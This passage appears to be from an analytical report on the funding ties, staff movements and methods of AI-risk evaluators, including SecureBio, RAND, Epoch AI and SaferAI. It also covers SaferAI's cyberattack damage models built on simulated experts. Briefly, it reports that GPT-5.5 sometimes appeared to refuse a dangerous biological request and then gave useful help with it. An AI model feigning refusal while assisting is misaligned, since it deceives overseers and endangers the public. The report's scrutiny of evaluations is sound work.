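In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation granted a much larger sum, $17.2 million, to SecureBio's detection division, which sequences the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs. SecureBio plans to use the money over a year to cut the time from sample to result from fourteen days to three, process more samples and take swabs in three more cities. The grant to this one division is nearly twice as large as all the philanthropists' grants to SecureBio in the earlier table combined. Those add up to about $9.6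 million for the whole organisation, and some of them cover three years.

The foundation is legally separate from the OpenAI company but closely tied to it. Its endowment is a roughly one-quarter stake in the company, and the two boards are almost identical. An OpenAI employee first approached SecureBio in May 2025. That employee and the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba later moved to the foundation and continued the talks.

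SecureBio has put real barriers between the grant and its AI team. Only the detection division may spend the money, which is held in a separate account, and the AI team has its own leadership and budget. The terms place no limits on what anyone at SecureBio may publish. Outbreak detection is useful whatever OpenAI's motives are. But both divisions belong to one organisation, so a big grant to one can free unrestricted money for the other.

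The head of detection considers payment for assessments a closer tie than the grant, because no division separates the AI team from that money. He worries less about open pressure than about assessments gradually becoming more generous without anyone asking, and he has invited outsiders to point out anything that looks too kind. He worries most that developers decide who gets access and on what terms, which gives an evaluator a reason to speak well of a company it hopes to test again. He would like governments to require access.

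A critic told him that admitting to the payments did nothing to improve them, and that a grant lasting several years would have left SecureBio freer. He replied that SecureBio had asked for only one year, which might have been a mistake. It probably was, at least for independence, because renewal will come up while the AI team is still assessing OpenAI's models. More funding may be available. Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising over $130 million in grants for making society more resilient to AI, and he listed independent bodies that evaluate models among the field's needs.

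### What the GPT-5.5 assessment can prove

SecureBio's best evidence that the money hasn't stopped it from criticizing is the GPT-5.5 assessment. In April 2026, SecureBio had been discussing the grant for months and still had no answer. The AI team's leaders knew this but published a report with serious criticisms anyway, including that the model sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous request and then gave useful help with it.

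This case counts strongly against crude censorship. It is weaker evidence against drift. To put invented numbers on it, suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that SecureBio is fully candid and that it has become slightly too kind. A candid SecureBio would publish criticisms like these nine times in ten, and a slightly kind one six times in ten. The reader's confidence that SecureBio is candid should then rise only from 50% to 60%:

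(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

SecureBio reported the finding about false refusals in the body of its assessment but left it out of the opening summary. The summary describes the model's refusals in conversation as "relatively robust", though it adds that changes in wording could weaken them and calls the potential for helping expert attackers a critical concern. SecureBio may have left the finding out because the summary had to cover several kinds of test with mixed results. But if SecureBio did become more generous, that would probably show in what it includes in the summary and how strongly it words it.

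The next assessment adds some evidence in SecureBio's favour. OpenAI let it test GPT-5.6 Sol about two months later, so SecureBio didn't lose access over its April criticism. SecureBio then reported that the released model refused only 66% of high-risk biological prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. OpenAI had suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio chose the methods. But the same post also thanks OpenAI for the opportunity and says that SecureBio looks forward to more work with developers.

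A better test for drift would compare many assessments. Readers could check whether SecureBio describes similar results more gently when the developer has paid, or whether its summaries changed after the grant. They could also compare its findings with another evaluator's on the same model. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has separate sections on the evaluations by SecureBio and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, although the two aren't entirely independent of each other because SecureBio also works for the Center.

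### When the assessor is also a supplier

SecureBio also helps developers build the models. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that the team gave developers training datasets, as well as lists of dangerous biological topics to filter out of the text that models learn from. Developers used this work in several frontier models. The team also licenses its tests to more than one developer and checks the quality of developers' own evaluations.

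SecureBio's filtering may well reduce misuse risk more than another published score would, because a model that never learned a dangerous technique can't easily teach it to anyone. But SecureBio would have a conflict of interest if it later assessed a model that it had helped to make safer, since a good result would promote its own filtering and a bad one would partly reflect on it. Accountants face a similar problem when they audit a company that they also advise.

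Mueller and Donoughe don't name the models, so a reader can't tell which assessments have this problem. SecureBio could fix that by stating in each report whether it had supplied data, filters or tests to the developer. Until it does, a reader should ask, especially when an assessment concludes that a model's safeguards work.

### The industry's pooled fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and also pay into its AI Safety Fund. The fund began in late 2023 and had over $10 million, some of it from philanthropists such as Jaan Tallinn. The forum announced that 11 groups had received more than $5 million in one round, an average of about $450,000 each. One of them, SecureBio, was funded to test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. Mueller and Donoughe mention several grants from the forum in 2025,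 including one for research on operational security.

The fund also helped pay for the VCT, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. Developer money therefore contributed to the test behind the Forecasting Research Institute's 1.5% epidemic estimate, though the institute itself may have received none. A reader who checked only the institute's funders would miss this.

Pooling the money makes it hard for any single developer to punish a grantee for a bad result. It does less to free grantees' choice of topic, because the fund selects the areas in which it invites proposals. The companies behind it share an interest in research on how to make models safer to release, and have much less interest in research on whether to stop building them. The fund's management has also moved closer to the companies. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, ran it until announcing its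 own closure in June 2025, and the forum then took over. SecureBio, FAR.AI and Nemesys Insights were grantees in the same round, and they made up half of the six-member consortium that SecureBio joined for its European Commission contract. Public money has added to these groups' developer funding more than it has replaced it.

The developers helped to fund the VCT, and their models then outscored human virologists on it, which made the models look more dangerous. This is some evidence that developers don't simply buy the results they want.

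A third party can also control publication. The forum and Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, co-funded a laboratory study of whether AI helps novices carry out biological work. They arranged for an independent board of biosafety and national security experts to review the results first, and that review determines whether and when the results are published. Some biological findings are kept secret for good reasons, but a reader who sees no result from such a study can't tell whether it was reassuring, alarming or delayed.

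### Gifts from staff and shares in AI companies

Gifts from developers' employees may soon become the largest and least visible form of developer money. Anthropic filed publicly to sell shares on 26 October 2026 (ABC News, *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares*, 2026). After the flotation, Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company has 5,300 employees and matches their gifts of shares with its own. He valued the founders' pledge at $112 billion at the flotation price, well above the earlier estimate. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at its $1.5 trillion valuation, into a public benefit fund. A grant from that fund would raise the same questions as one from the OpenAI Foundation.

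Anthropic's safety policy recommends outside reviewers and requires that they have no financial interest in the company. Transformer quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, as saying that employees could be "a major source of donations" for the sort of nonprofits that might do the reviews. A reviewer that owns no Anthropic shares could still depend on donations from people who own many.

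Anthropic's staff have made no known gifts to any of the five nonprofits since the filing. This means very little so far, because many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some gifts may never become public, because Anthropic works with providers of donor-advised funds. Epoch AI names its larger individual donors but not their employers, so readers have to look those up.

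Earlier gifts are possible too, since Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026. SecureBio's head of detection has said that money from Anthropic's employees raises the same concern as money from OpenAI, because SecureBio assesses both companies' models. He gave no amounts, but said that refusing all money linked to AI companies, including Coefficient Giving's, would have made the detection work extremely hard to fund. A strict rule against such money could therefore close some useful projects or greatly shrink them.

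Epoch AI is the only one of the five groups whose AI shareholdings are described here. It says that its semiconductor and AI stocks are part of a diversified portfolio, but doesn't name the companies or give the amount. The shares give it a mild reason to prefer findings that are good for the whole industry, since news of fast progress might raise their value, while evidence of serious misuse could lead to strict regulation and lower it. The effect on a benchmark score is probably small. The shares would matter more if Epoch AI could trade just before publishing data on chips or data centres that investors care about, so a reader should ask who decides on trades and when. Epoch AI also advises investors, including Bridgewater's AIA Labs and Sequoia Capital Global Equities. It is also worth asking whether the other four groups hold AI shares, because even an ordinary stock-market fund is likely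 to include some AI companies.

### SaferAI, RAND and the Forecasting Research Institute

None of SaferAI's known funders is a frontier developer, but the list is incomplete, so this is weak evidence that it takes no developer money. Developer funding would matter more for SaferAI than for most groups because SaferAI also rates how well developers manage risk, so it could be rating its own funder.

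RAND received $2.9 million from the private sector in the 2025 financial year, which is a rough upper limit on direct payments from developers that year. If all of it had come from developers and gone to CAST, it would have been about $39,000 per CAST employee. The limit doesn't cover gifts from developers' employees or from foundations linked to developers, which RAND could have recorded under another heading. Readers can also check whether RAND's list of larger supporters includes any developers.

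The grants in the earlier table aren't the Forecasting Research Institute's whole budget, so it's unclear whether the institute has taken money directly from developers. Anyone relying on the epidemic estimate should ask the institute whether a developer paid for any related work.

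## How to trace the movement of people

A nonprofit can refuse all money from AI developers and still employ people who have worked for one or would like to. Hope of a future job, loyalty to former colleagues, or a shared outlook can affect its risk estimates.

A researcher who hopes to work for a company may, without noticing, choose the milder of two fair descriptions when she writes up a test of its model. Economists have looked for this effect among credit-rating analysts who went on to work for companies they had rated. The hope of a job could also lead her to choose the more alarming description, because a striking warning may impress the company's safety team more than a dull result.

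Loyalty matters more for people who have already left a developer. They may accept an old colleague's word that a safeguard works when they would have asked a stranger for proof. If they left angry, they may instead demand more proof from the old colleague than from a stranger. People can also keep a former employer's outlook. If a company treats novices as the main danger, people who learned the subject there may build their risk models around novices and barely consider skilled groups.

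People who make these moves also bring knowledge that is hard to get any other way. Someone who has worked at a developer knows roughly which records of attempted misuse it keeps, how its staff prepare a model for testing and who can delay a release. An outsider may not know what to ask for. A past job at a developer is therefore a good reason to check an estimate more closely, but rarely enough to reject it.

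### Building the record

A reader can save a dated copy of the group's staff page and compare it with older copies in a web archive. If a name has disappeared, the reader can look for an announcement from the new employer, since organisations tend to advertise arrivals more than departures. A researcher who joined an AI developer soon after a study may have been hoping for a job there while working on it, and one who had left a developer shortly before the study may still have felt loyal to that company.

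Author affiliations link a person to an employer and a particular piece of work. In SaferAI's cyber report, Murray and colleagues list Alejandro Tlaie Boria under Pour Demain, a policy think tank, and explain in a footnote that he did the work while at SaferAI, so he had changed jobs by the time the report came out. Web summaries can omit affiliations. For example, GovAI's page for the Forecasting Research Institute study lists 13 names without their employers.

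Some sources are only reliable enough to provide leads. According to Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site, Anjali Gopal, who co-led SecureBio's AI project, moved to Anthropic. Gopal signed a submission to NIST with Jeyapragasan and SecureBio's co-founder, Esvelt, which supports the claim about her role at SecureBio but doesn't confirm the move. A dated statement from Gopal or Anthropic would. The move matters because SecureBio assesses Anthropic's models, and Anthropic would have hired someone who knows how SecureBio designs its tests.

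Even a careful record will miss job applications, offers people turned down, and shares they kept after leaving a company. The shares could easily be the largest tie. A former Anthropic employee's staff page might list only a job that ended years ago, while the person still owns stock worth more than a nonprofit would pay them in a lifetime. Readers can ask whether a group makes its staff declare shares and current job applications, and whether anyone with either worked on the risk estimate.

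### Jason Matheny and Anthropic's trust

Jason Matheny came to RAND from the White House, where he led policy on technology and national security. RAND (2022) announced that he would become its president on 5 July that year. In 2023 he became one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors and was due to elect a majority within four years. Anthropic said its board chose the trustees after a year-long search, that they served one-year terms, and that the arrangements insulated them from any financial interest in the company.

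Matheny therefore had responsibilities as a trustee but no shares. His role still mattered because RAND was helping the government write rules for the AI industry while he, as RAND's president, had a say in who would govern one of the industry's largest companies. According to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), which summarises a Politico story, RAND had a critical part in drafting the order, including its reporting requirements for AI. President Biden signed it in October 2023, while Matheny was still a trustee.

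Matheny stepped down that December. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) quotes Anthropic's explanation that he left "to preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work. The Politico story appeared the same month, but there is no public evidence that it prompted him to leave. He left before the Trust announced its first known choice of director, Jay Kreps, in May 2024. His resignation removed the formal conflict fairly early, but it couldn't undo the overlap with the executive order.

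News of Matheny's departure spread slowly. Stein-Perlman, who followed Anthropic's governance closely, assumed in 2024 that Matheny was still a trustee, then corrected himself. Pasricha's organisation chart *Anthropic* still listed Matheny in November 2025, almost two years after he left. Anyone who cites the tie should say when it began and ended, because it is relevant to what RAND published in late 2023 but much less so to a RAND study from 2026.

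A grant from the same period shows why it helps to check people and money together. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* entry lists a $10.5 million gift in October 2023 for Matheny to spend at his discretion, recommended by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser was on Anthropic's board until the following May, according to Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*. So an Anthropic director recommended the gift, and Matheny, an Anthropic trustee, decided how to spend it. This doesn't show that either man acted improperly, but a reader who checked only RAND's list of donors would see a philanthropist and miss the connection to a developer.

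Matheny still leads RAND. In January 2026, RAND made Jim Mitre its chief research officer, responsible for keeping its analysis objective (RAND, 2026). Mitre had previously run Global and Emerging Risks, the division that contains the AI centre, CAST. He should know the weak points of its work well, but he may be slow to criticise studies he once oversaw. In March, RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026) announced that Chorev, a former State Department official, would run the division.

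RAND's *Leadership* page lists 23 trustees and gives no job at a frontier developer for any of them. Several trustees are former senior government officials, including a defense secretary and two directors of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Since RAND also gets most of its revenue from federal agencies, its closeness to the US security establishment is probably a bigger concern than its ties to developers. The division that contains CAST has its own advisory board, which is worth checking separately.

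### Epoch AI and Mechanize

In April 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett left Epoch AI to found Mechanize. The company planned to build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data to help AI agents learn to do people's jobs, and hoped eventually to automate the whole economy. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) described the backlash against Besiroglu for wanting to replace all human workers.

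People in AI safety, many of whom had thought of Epoch AI as part of their field, had a more specific complaint. They said charitable donors had paid Mechanize's founders while they learned what AI couldn't yet do and how to measure it, and the founders would now use that knowledge to speed AI up. One critic asked whether Mechanize would have to pay to use Epoch AI's benchmarks. Another noted that Epoch AI had been raising money in early 2023 to last until September 2025, and asked whether it should return unspent donations if its outlook had changed since. Some people also suggested that the founders had begun the work while still at Epoch AI, but nobody produced firm evidence.

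Epoch AI publicly wished the three well. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, said that the staff held a range of views and that his own views did not represent the organisation's. He had helped start Epoch AI to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He added that people who disagree with him still rely heavily on Epoch AI's data.

Outsiders can know little about staff members' career plans. In January 2025, Besiroglu was publicly explaining Epoch AI's FrontierMath contract with OpenAI. Three months later, he was launching a company whose obvious customers are businesses that train AI agents. There is no sign that his plans affected the contract, but a reader could not have learned about them from a staff page in January.

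Epoch AI's record is more encouraging about intellectual independence. Coefficient Giving supplies about 96% of the donations Epoch AI lists, yet Epoch AI employed people who openly thought the case for AI risk was weak. One of its founders had said on Epoch AI's YouTube channel that human-level AI was 30 to 40 years away. Some critics concluded that such groups should hire people who share the concerns of AI safety donors. Hiring that way might well prevent another startup like Mechanize, but it would also give everyone else less reason to trust the results.

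The table gives the main documented moves, along with the unconfirmed one at SecureBio.

| Group | Person | Move | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Jason Matheny | From the White House to president of RAND | July 2022 | RAND |
| RAND | Jason Matheny | Became a trustee at Anthropic, then resigned | 2023; left in December | Anthropic; Stein-Perlman |
| RAND | Matan Chorev | Former State Department official became head of the division containing CAST | March 2026 | RAND |
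| Epoch AI | Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett | Left to found Mechanize | April 2025 | Dyos; Barnett's launch post |
| SecureBio | Anjali Gopal | Reported move to Anthropic | Unconfirmed | Longterm Wiki |
| SaferAI | Alejandro Tlaie Boria | To Pour Demain | By the end of 2025 | Murray and colleagues |
| Open Philanthropy (funder) | Luke Muehlhauser | Left Anthropic's board to focus on grantmaking | May 2024 | Anthropic |

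No one is known to have moved between a frontier developer and either SaferAI or the Forecasting Research Institute. This is only mildly reassuring, because small organisations often don't announce departures.

### When the same people are behind several figures

People can also connect two groups without changing jobs, by helping to write or review each other's work. SaferAI's cyber report has 20 authors. Nine did the work at SaferAI, and the other 11 came from ten organisations, including RAND, Cisco, Harvard and the Alan Turing Institute. None of the listed employers is a frontier developer. The closest is Irregular, where Omer Nevo works, because it tests models for developers, and the developers' system cards are the best place to check which ones. A security company has some reason not to upset its clients, but it also sells more testing when people think the threat is serious, so this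 tie could push an estimate in either direction. Having Jair Aguirre of RAND as an author makes the report better informed, but it also means that praise from RAND would not be fully independent.

The overlap is greater for epidemics. Luca Righetti of GovAI and Seth Donoughe of SecureBio helped write the Forecasting Research Institute's study, which relied on SecureBio's own test.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), published by GovAI, looks like a second opinion. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or very small group would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI could coach people through the laboratory work and the planning. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model, and their median estimates were 0.1% without such AI and 0.6% with it. The Forecasting Research Institute's estimates were 0.3% and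 1.5%. In all three sets of estimates, the risk with such AI is roughly five to seven times the risk without it.

But Righetti is an author of both studies. The institute helped him run a survey for his report, and he thanks Donoughe, Gopal, SecureBio's co-founder Kevin Esvelt and the institute's Ezra Karger for discussions or interviews. He also thanks Holden Karnofsky, whom Anthropic had hired by then. GovAI put the report through double-blind peer review, which is a useful check on its reasoning but doesn't make the two estimates independent. The studies also measure different things, since Righetti covers only lone attackers and very small groups, while the institute asked about human-caused epidemics in general.

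*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a later survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, also found a median of 0.3%, this time for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. This third figure adds less support than it may appear to, because both surveys came from the same institute and Bridget Williams worked on both. The answers also varied widely, with the middle half running from 0.005% to 1%.

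A simple formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra estimates. If *n* estimates are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, averaging them is worth as much as averaging this many unrelated estimates:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Nobody knows *r* for these groups. If it were 0.6, three estimates would be equivalent to about 1.4 unrelated ones (3 ÷ 2.2), and even a hundred would be equivalent to fewer than 1.7. A reader who treated the three epidemic figures as separate confirmations would then be far too confident.

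Forecasters with quite different backgrounds can still err in the same direction. Parry and colleagues asked superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict what percentage of novices with AI help would complete three core laboratory tasks in a trial. The median superforecaster said 16%, the median virologist said 40%, and the biosecurity experts' median was in between. The actual result was 5%. All three medians were too high, and any average of them would have been at least 16%.

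## SaferAI's cyberattack estimates: who made them and how

SaferAI published its method and nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in December 2025. For eight of the nine, SaferAI got its estimates of how much AI helps attackers from a language model it had told to answer as a cybersecurity expert. Human experts estimated this for only one scenario, in which a criminal gang attacks a small company with ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. Murray and colleagues show their full working for that scenario, so it is the best one for following the method's six steps.

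### Choosing the attacks and estimating damage without AI

SaferAI began with 560 possible combinations of types of attacker, target and attack. Murray and colleagues shortened the list by dropping unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence companies, favouring attacks that criminals had often carried out, and keeping only scenarios in which they expected AI to give attackers noticeable help. The remaining nine range from an amateur who tricks companies into paying false invoices to a state that steals missile designs. The others are data theft, the sale of stolen logins, attacks that flood a website with traffic, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large power networks.

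The second step was to split each scenario into the four factors of the risk equation. SaferAI split the probability of success further, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what hackers do during an attack. To succeed against the small company, the gang must get into the network, run its own code, gain an administrator's powers, find the valuable files, spread to other machines, collect the data, stay in contact with its own servers, copy the data out and lock the files. If it fails at any point, the whole attack fails, so the probabilities multiply:

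0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 6.4%

Experts find a narrow question easier to answer than a broad one, but a detailed list of steps can leave out routes that real attackers would find. An expert answering a broad question might have allowed for those routes.

The third step was the baseline. SaferAI took it from crime reports, company surveys and case studies, mostly from before attackers used AI widely. Nobody had counted the gangs that attack in this particular way, so Murray and colleagues started from a rough figure of 700 groups and individuals who rent ransomware from its makers, and narrowed it down:

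700 renters → 200 gangs of about ten people → 80 that attack companies of this size → 32 that both steal and lock files → about 10 that break in through flaws in public-facing software

Some of these cuts have weak support. SaferAI assumed that 40% of the gangs both steal and lock files, although other sources it cites found data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases. Using 83% would give about 19 gangs and nearly double the estimated damage. That share may be too high, since some gangs steal files without locking them, but the choice of a single source can change the estimate substantially.

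SaferAI estimated the number of attempts per year in three ways. It got 150 from a gang's working hours, 350 from past attacks, and 400 from the income a gang needs to stay together, and it settled on 200. The figure of 350 assumes that about 10% of attempts succeed, but SaferAI's own probabilities for each step multiply to 6.4%. At that rate, the estimate from past attacks would be about 550, above the top of SaferAI's range.

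A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, because only about 30% of victims pay. The baseline is therefore:

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

As a check, SaferAI scaled up these gangs' ransom income to cover all ransomware criminals. It got about $600 million a year, compared with a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. The baseline is therefore less likely to be far off. But the check relies on the same rough figure of 700, and ransoms make up only a fifth of the damage.

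### Turning benchmark scores into damage

For the fourth step, SaferAI looked at two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and chose Cybench, which consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. SaferAI wanted tests that other researchers trusted, that the best models had not yet mastered and that it could rank by difficulty. It rejected most of the others because they used multiple-choice questions or had an AI model mark the answers.

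It then linked each factor to one of the two benchmarks, and some of the links are loose. It used Cybench as a proxy for a gang's skill at ransom negotiation because the benchmark includes some cryptography, and good encryption might strengthen the gang's position. Murray and colleagues admit that neither benchmark suits this factor, and many of their human experts found it hard to relate Cybench to negotiating skill.

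In the fifth step, experts estimated probabilities such as the gang's chance of getting into the network, assuming an AI model could solve a given task and all easier ones more than nine times out of ten but usually failed at anything harder.

Real models can fail easy tasks and solve harder ones. In the best BountyBench result SaferAI knew of, the AI solved five of the 47 tasks, which SaferAI had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. To get a single limit, SaferAI added these ranks, which gave 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including the 15th would go past 113, so SaferAI treated the AI as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. The AI had actually solved only two of those 14, plus three much harder tasks.

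The last step combines the experts' answers through 100,000 random draws. Each draw takes every value from a single expert's ranges. This matters because an expert who expects AI to help with one part of an attack may well expect it to help with the others.

The table shows the main factors for the small-company scenario. Each cell gives the most likely value, followed by a 90% range where there is one. The estimates in the two columns with AI come from simulated experts.

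| Factor | Little or no AI help | Late-2025 AI | AI that has mastered both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Getting into the network | 60% (25–90%) | 66% (18–93%) | 77% (25–92%) |
| Running code | 50% (20–90%) | 61% (10–92%) | 60% (23–90%) |
| Gaining an administrator's powers | 70% (25–90%) | 76% (18–95%) | 82% (26–95%) |
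| Spreading to other machines | 65% (50–80%) | 70% (45–86%) | 71% (46–89%) |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.65m ($0.3m–$1.5m) | $0.70m ($0.28m–$1.8m) | $0.76m ($0.38m–$1.5m) |
| Total damage per year | $102m | $103m ($9m–$1.7bn) | $196m ($30m–$2.9bn) |

Late-2025 AI could have added risk even though the first two totals are almost equal. SaferAI got $102 million by multiplying the most likely values, while $103 million is the most common result among the random draws. A few enormous results can pull the average far above the most common one, so SaferAI measures uplift by comparing averages. Anyone who quotes one of these figures should say which kind it is.

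The top of SaferAI's range for late-2025 AI is about 200 times the bottom. The range covers only the experts' doubts about the numbers they gave, and doesn't account for the possibility that SaferAI left out an important route of attack or chose an unsuitable benchmark.

### Who supplied the judgements

| Judgement | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Which scenarios to model | SaferAI, in consultation with four cybersecurity experts |
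| Baseline values | SaferAI, with one expert reviewing each model |
| Effect of AI on ransomware against small companies | Nine cybersecurity experts, and separately the simulated experts |
| Effect of AI in the other eight scenarios | Five simulated experts |
| Whether the simulated estimates were plausible | One cybersecurity expert |

SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts to its Delphi study, and nine accepted. Each expert had to judge ten factors at five levels of AI capability, giving a best guess, a low value, a high value and a confidence level each time, for a total of 200 numbers per round. There were two rounds, and superforecasters led an online discussion between them. The exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

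Murray and colleagues don't name the nine panelists, so readers would have to ask SaferAI whether any of them have ties to developers. Some of the report's outside authors may have been on the panel. The people who accepted the invitation may differ from the 34 who didn't, for instance by being more interested in AI risk.

A panel of nine can bring out the main arguments. One of the best was about whether AI would increase the number of gangs. Some experts thought it would let new criminals in, while others replied that technical skill isn't the main barrier. Newcomers have to win the trust of the groups that rent out ransomware, and AI doesn't obviously help with that. One of those groups, LockBit, demanded a deposit of one bitcoin.

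The average of nine people's estimates isn't reliable when one of them has an extreme view. If eight experts think AI will double the damage and the ninth thinks it will multiply it by 50, the average multiplier is 7.3, which none of them believes. Something like this seems to have happened in SaferAI's panel, because the average damage was higher than at least three quarters of the random draws.

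Some answers also look like mistakes. One expert gave a value with AI that was only a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability. SaferAI checked whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. Some clearly were, but for others there was almost no connection between certainty and disagreement.

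### The test with three false estimates

SaferAI tested its review process by planting errors. It gave one reviewer a baseline with twelve probabilities, three of which it had changed, along with the reasons for them. Murray and colleagues report that he objected to all three.

| Step | Real estimate | False estimate | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | 50% | 85% | "Probably a little high", perhaps 60% |
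| Gaining an administrator's powers | 70% | 90% | "A little high, too" |
| Collecting the data | 90% | 25% | Not a significant obstacle |

The authors conclude that the process works as planned, at least for cyber risk. The evidence for that is thin. A reviewer who notices only 37% of such errors would still catch three out of three about one time in twenty:

0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05

SaferAI had also warned him that there might be false values, so he was probably more suspicious than a reviewer would normally be. Two of his three comments were mild, and someone who called every estimate a little high would have made the same two. To rule that out, we would need to see his comments on the nine genuine estimates, but the paper gives only his comments on the false ones.

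The test also covered only the baseline, for which reviewers can draw on past attacks. They have much less evidence for judging the effect of future AI, and one person reviewed all of the simulated experts' estimates of that effect. A more useful test would be to plant errors among those estimates and have several reviewers check them without knowing about the errors.

### How the simulated experts differed from the human ones

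The simulated experts are copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. SaferAI gave each copy a different professional profile, such as malware analyst or network defense specialist, and asked it to reason through each question before giving a number.

The simulated experts' probability estimates differed from the human panel's by less than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the cost of an attack, were often lower than the panel's, by up to 70%. These gaps multiply, so the human panel's estimate of how much AI increases total damage could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'.

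The human panel also assumed a weaker AI on one benchmark, Cybench, yet still expected more harm than the simulated experts did. SaferAI had asked the panel about fewer tasks, so it had to round the late-2025 Cybench level down further for them. It used a puzzle that the fastest human team had solved in 11 minutes, instead of the 43-minute puzzle it used for the simulated experts.

SaferAI's instructions to the model may explain part of the difference. In the prompts that Murray and colleagues published, SaferAI tells the model that it has been overconfident in the past and that AI mistakes make an attack more likely to fail. One profile in the cyber report describes a specialist who makes "conservative estimates on attacker capabilities", and none describes someone who attacks networks for a living. SaferAI could easily test this explanation by changing the prompts and running the questions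 again.

The simulated experts were also less consistent about how AI capability affects risk. They sometimes expected a more capable AI to help attackers less. For running code, in the table above, their most likely value falls from 61% to 60%. The human panel became less certain as the imagined AI became more capable, which is sensible because nobody had yet seen such systems, but the simulated experts showed no such pattern.

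SaferAI has some evidence for using them. In earlier tests, their estimates changed sensibly when SaferAI varied the attacker's skill or the target's defences, and closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts. The estimates were also similar whichever of the two benchmarks SaferAI used. But consistent estimates can still be wrong, and closely matching only one of the two human groups is a mixed result.

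Using AI to assess AI is especially circular here because Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the estimates for eight scenarios, and its own Cybench score set the late-2025 level of AI capability. There is no sign that Anthropic tried to influence the answers, but Anthropic's training of Claude shapes how it writes about cybercrime, and SaferAI can't inspect that training. Repeating the work with models from two or three other developers would show how much the estimates depend on the model used.

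### What the nine models found

Murray and colleagues found that late-2025 AI increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The exceptions were ransomware against large companies and state espionage. Their totals for AI that had mastered both benchmarks were significantly higher still. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and skilled attackers didn't consistently gain more or less than amateurs.

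SaferAI's finding that AI increased risk in seven of nine scenarios is weaker evidence than it appears. SaferAI had picked only scenarios in which it expected AI to help attackers, so most were likely to show an increase. The figure doesn't show what share of all cyberattacks AI makes worse. The same language model also estimated AI's effect in every scenario, so the nine results aren't independent.

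The two exceptions are doubtful as well. The simulated experts did argue that AI tools of the time would cause delays and mislead skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, and that alone can lower an average. SaferAI uses this formula for quantities such as the number of attackers:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline number of attackers has a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 40. The average is 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps the 10 but gives a range of 8 to 12, the average falls to 10. The model would then show AI reducing the number of attackers by about a quarter, although nobody has claimed that it does. SaferAI acknowledges this effect and could largely remove it by asking experts how much AI changes each baseline value.

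SaferAI's largest estimated increase from late-2025 AI was in the false-invoice scenario. The simulated experts' reasons were plausible, since language models can write personalised emails and gather information about victims, but neither benchmark tests those skills. That estimate therefore depends mostly on assumptions about phishing already built into the language model that simulated the experts, and very little on the benchmark scores.

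SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but thinks the models can help people compare risks and see whether they are rising or falling. Using the models to judge the general direction is reasonable, but I would be wary of ranking the scenarios by uplift. For small-company ransomware, estimates from human and simulated experts could differ by more than a factor of ten, and an error that large in another scenario could easily change its rank.

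It is also unclear whether the totals are too high or too low. SaferAI assumes that attackers have full use of the AI with no working safeguards, and that defenders don't respond with AI of their own. Both assumptions raise the estimates. But the simulated experts were cautious, the BountyBench scores were out of date, and the method probably understates rare, very costly attacks. The figures also don't describe the risk from a particular product as released, because its safeguards may stop some attackers.

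### Why SaferAI made these choices

SaferAI gives reasons for its main choices, but its resources and interests suggest others.

| Choice | SaferAI's stated reason | Possible further explanation |
|---|---|---|
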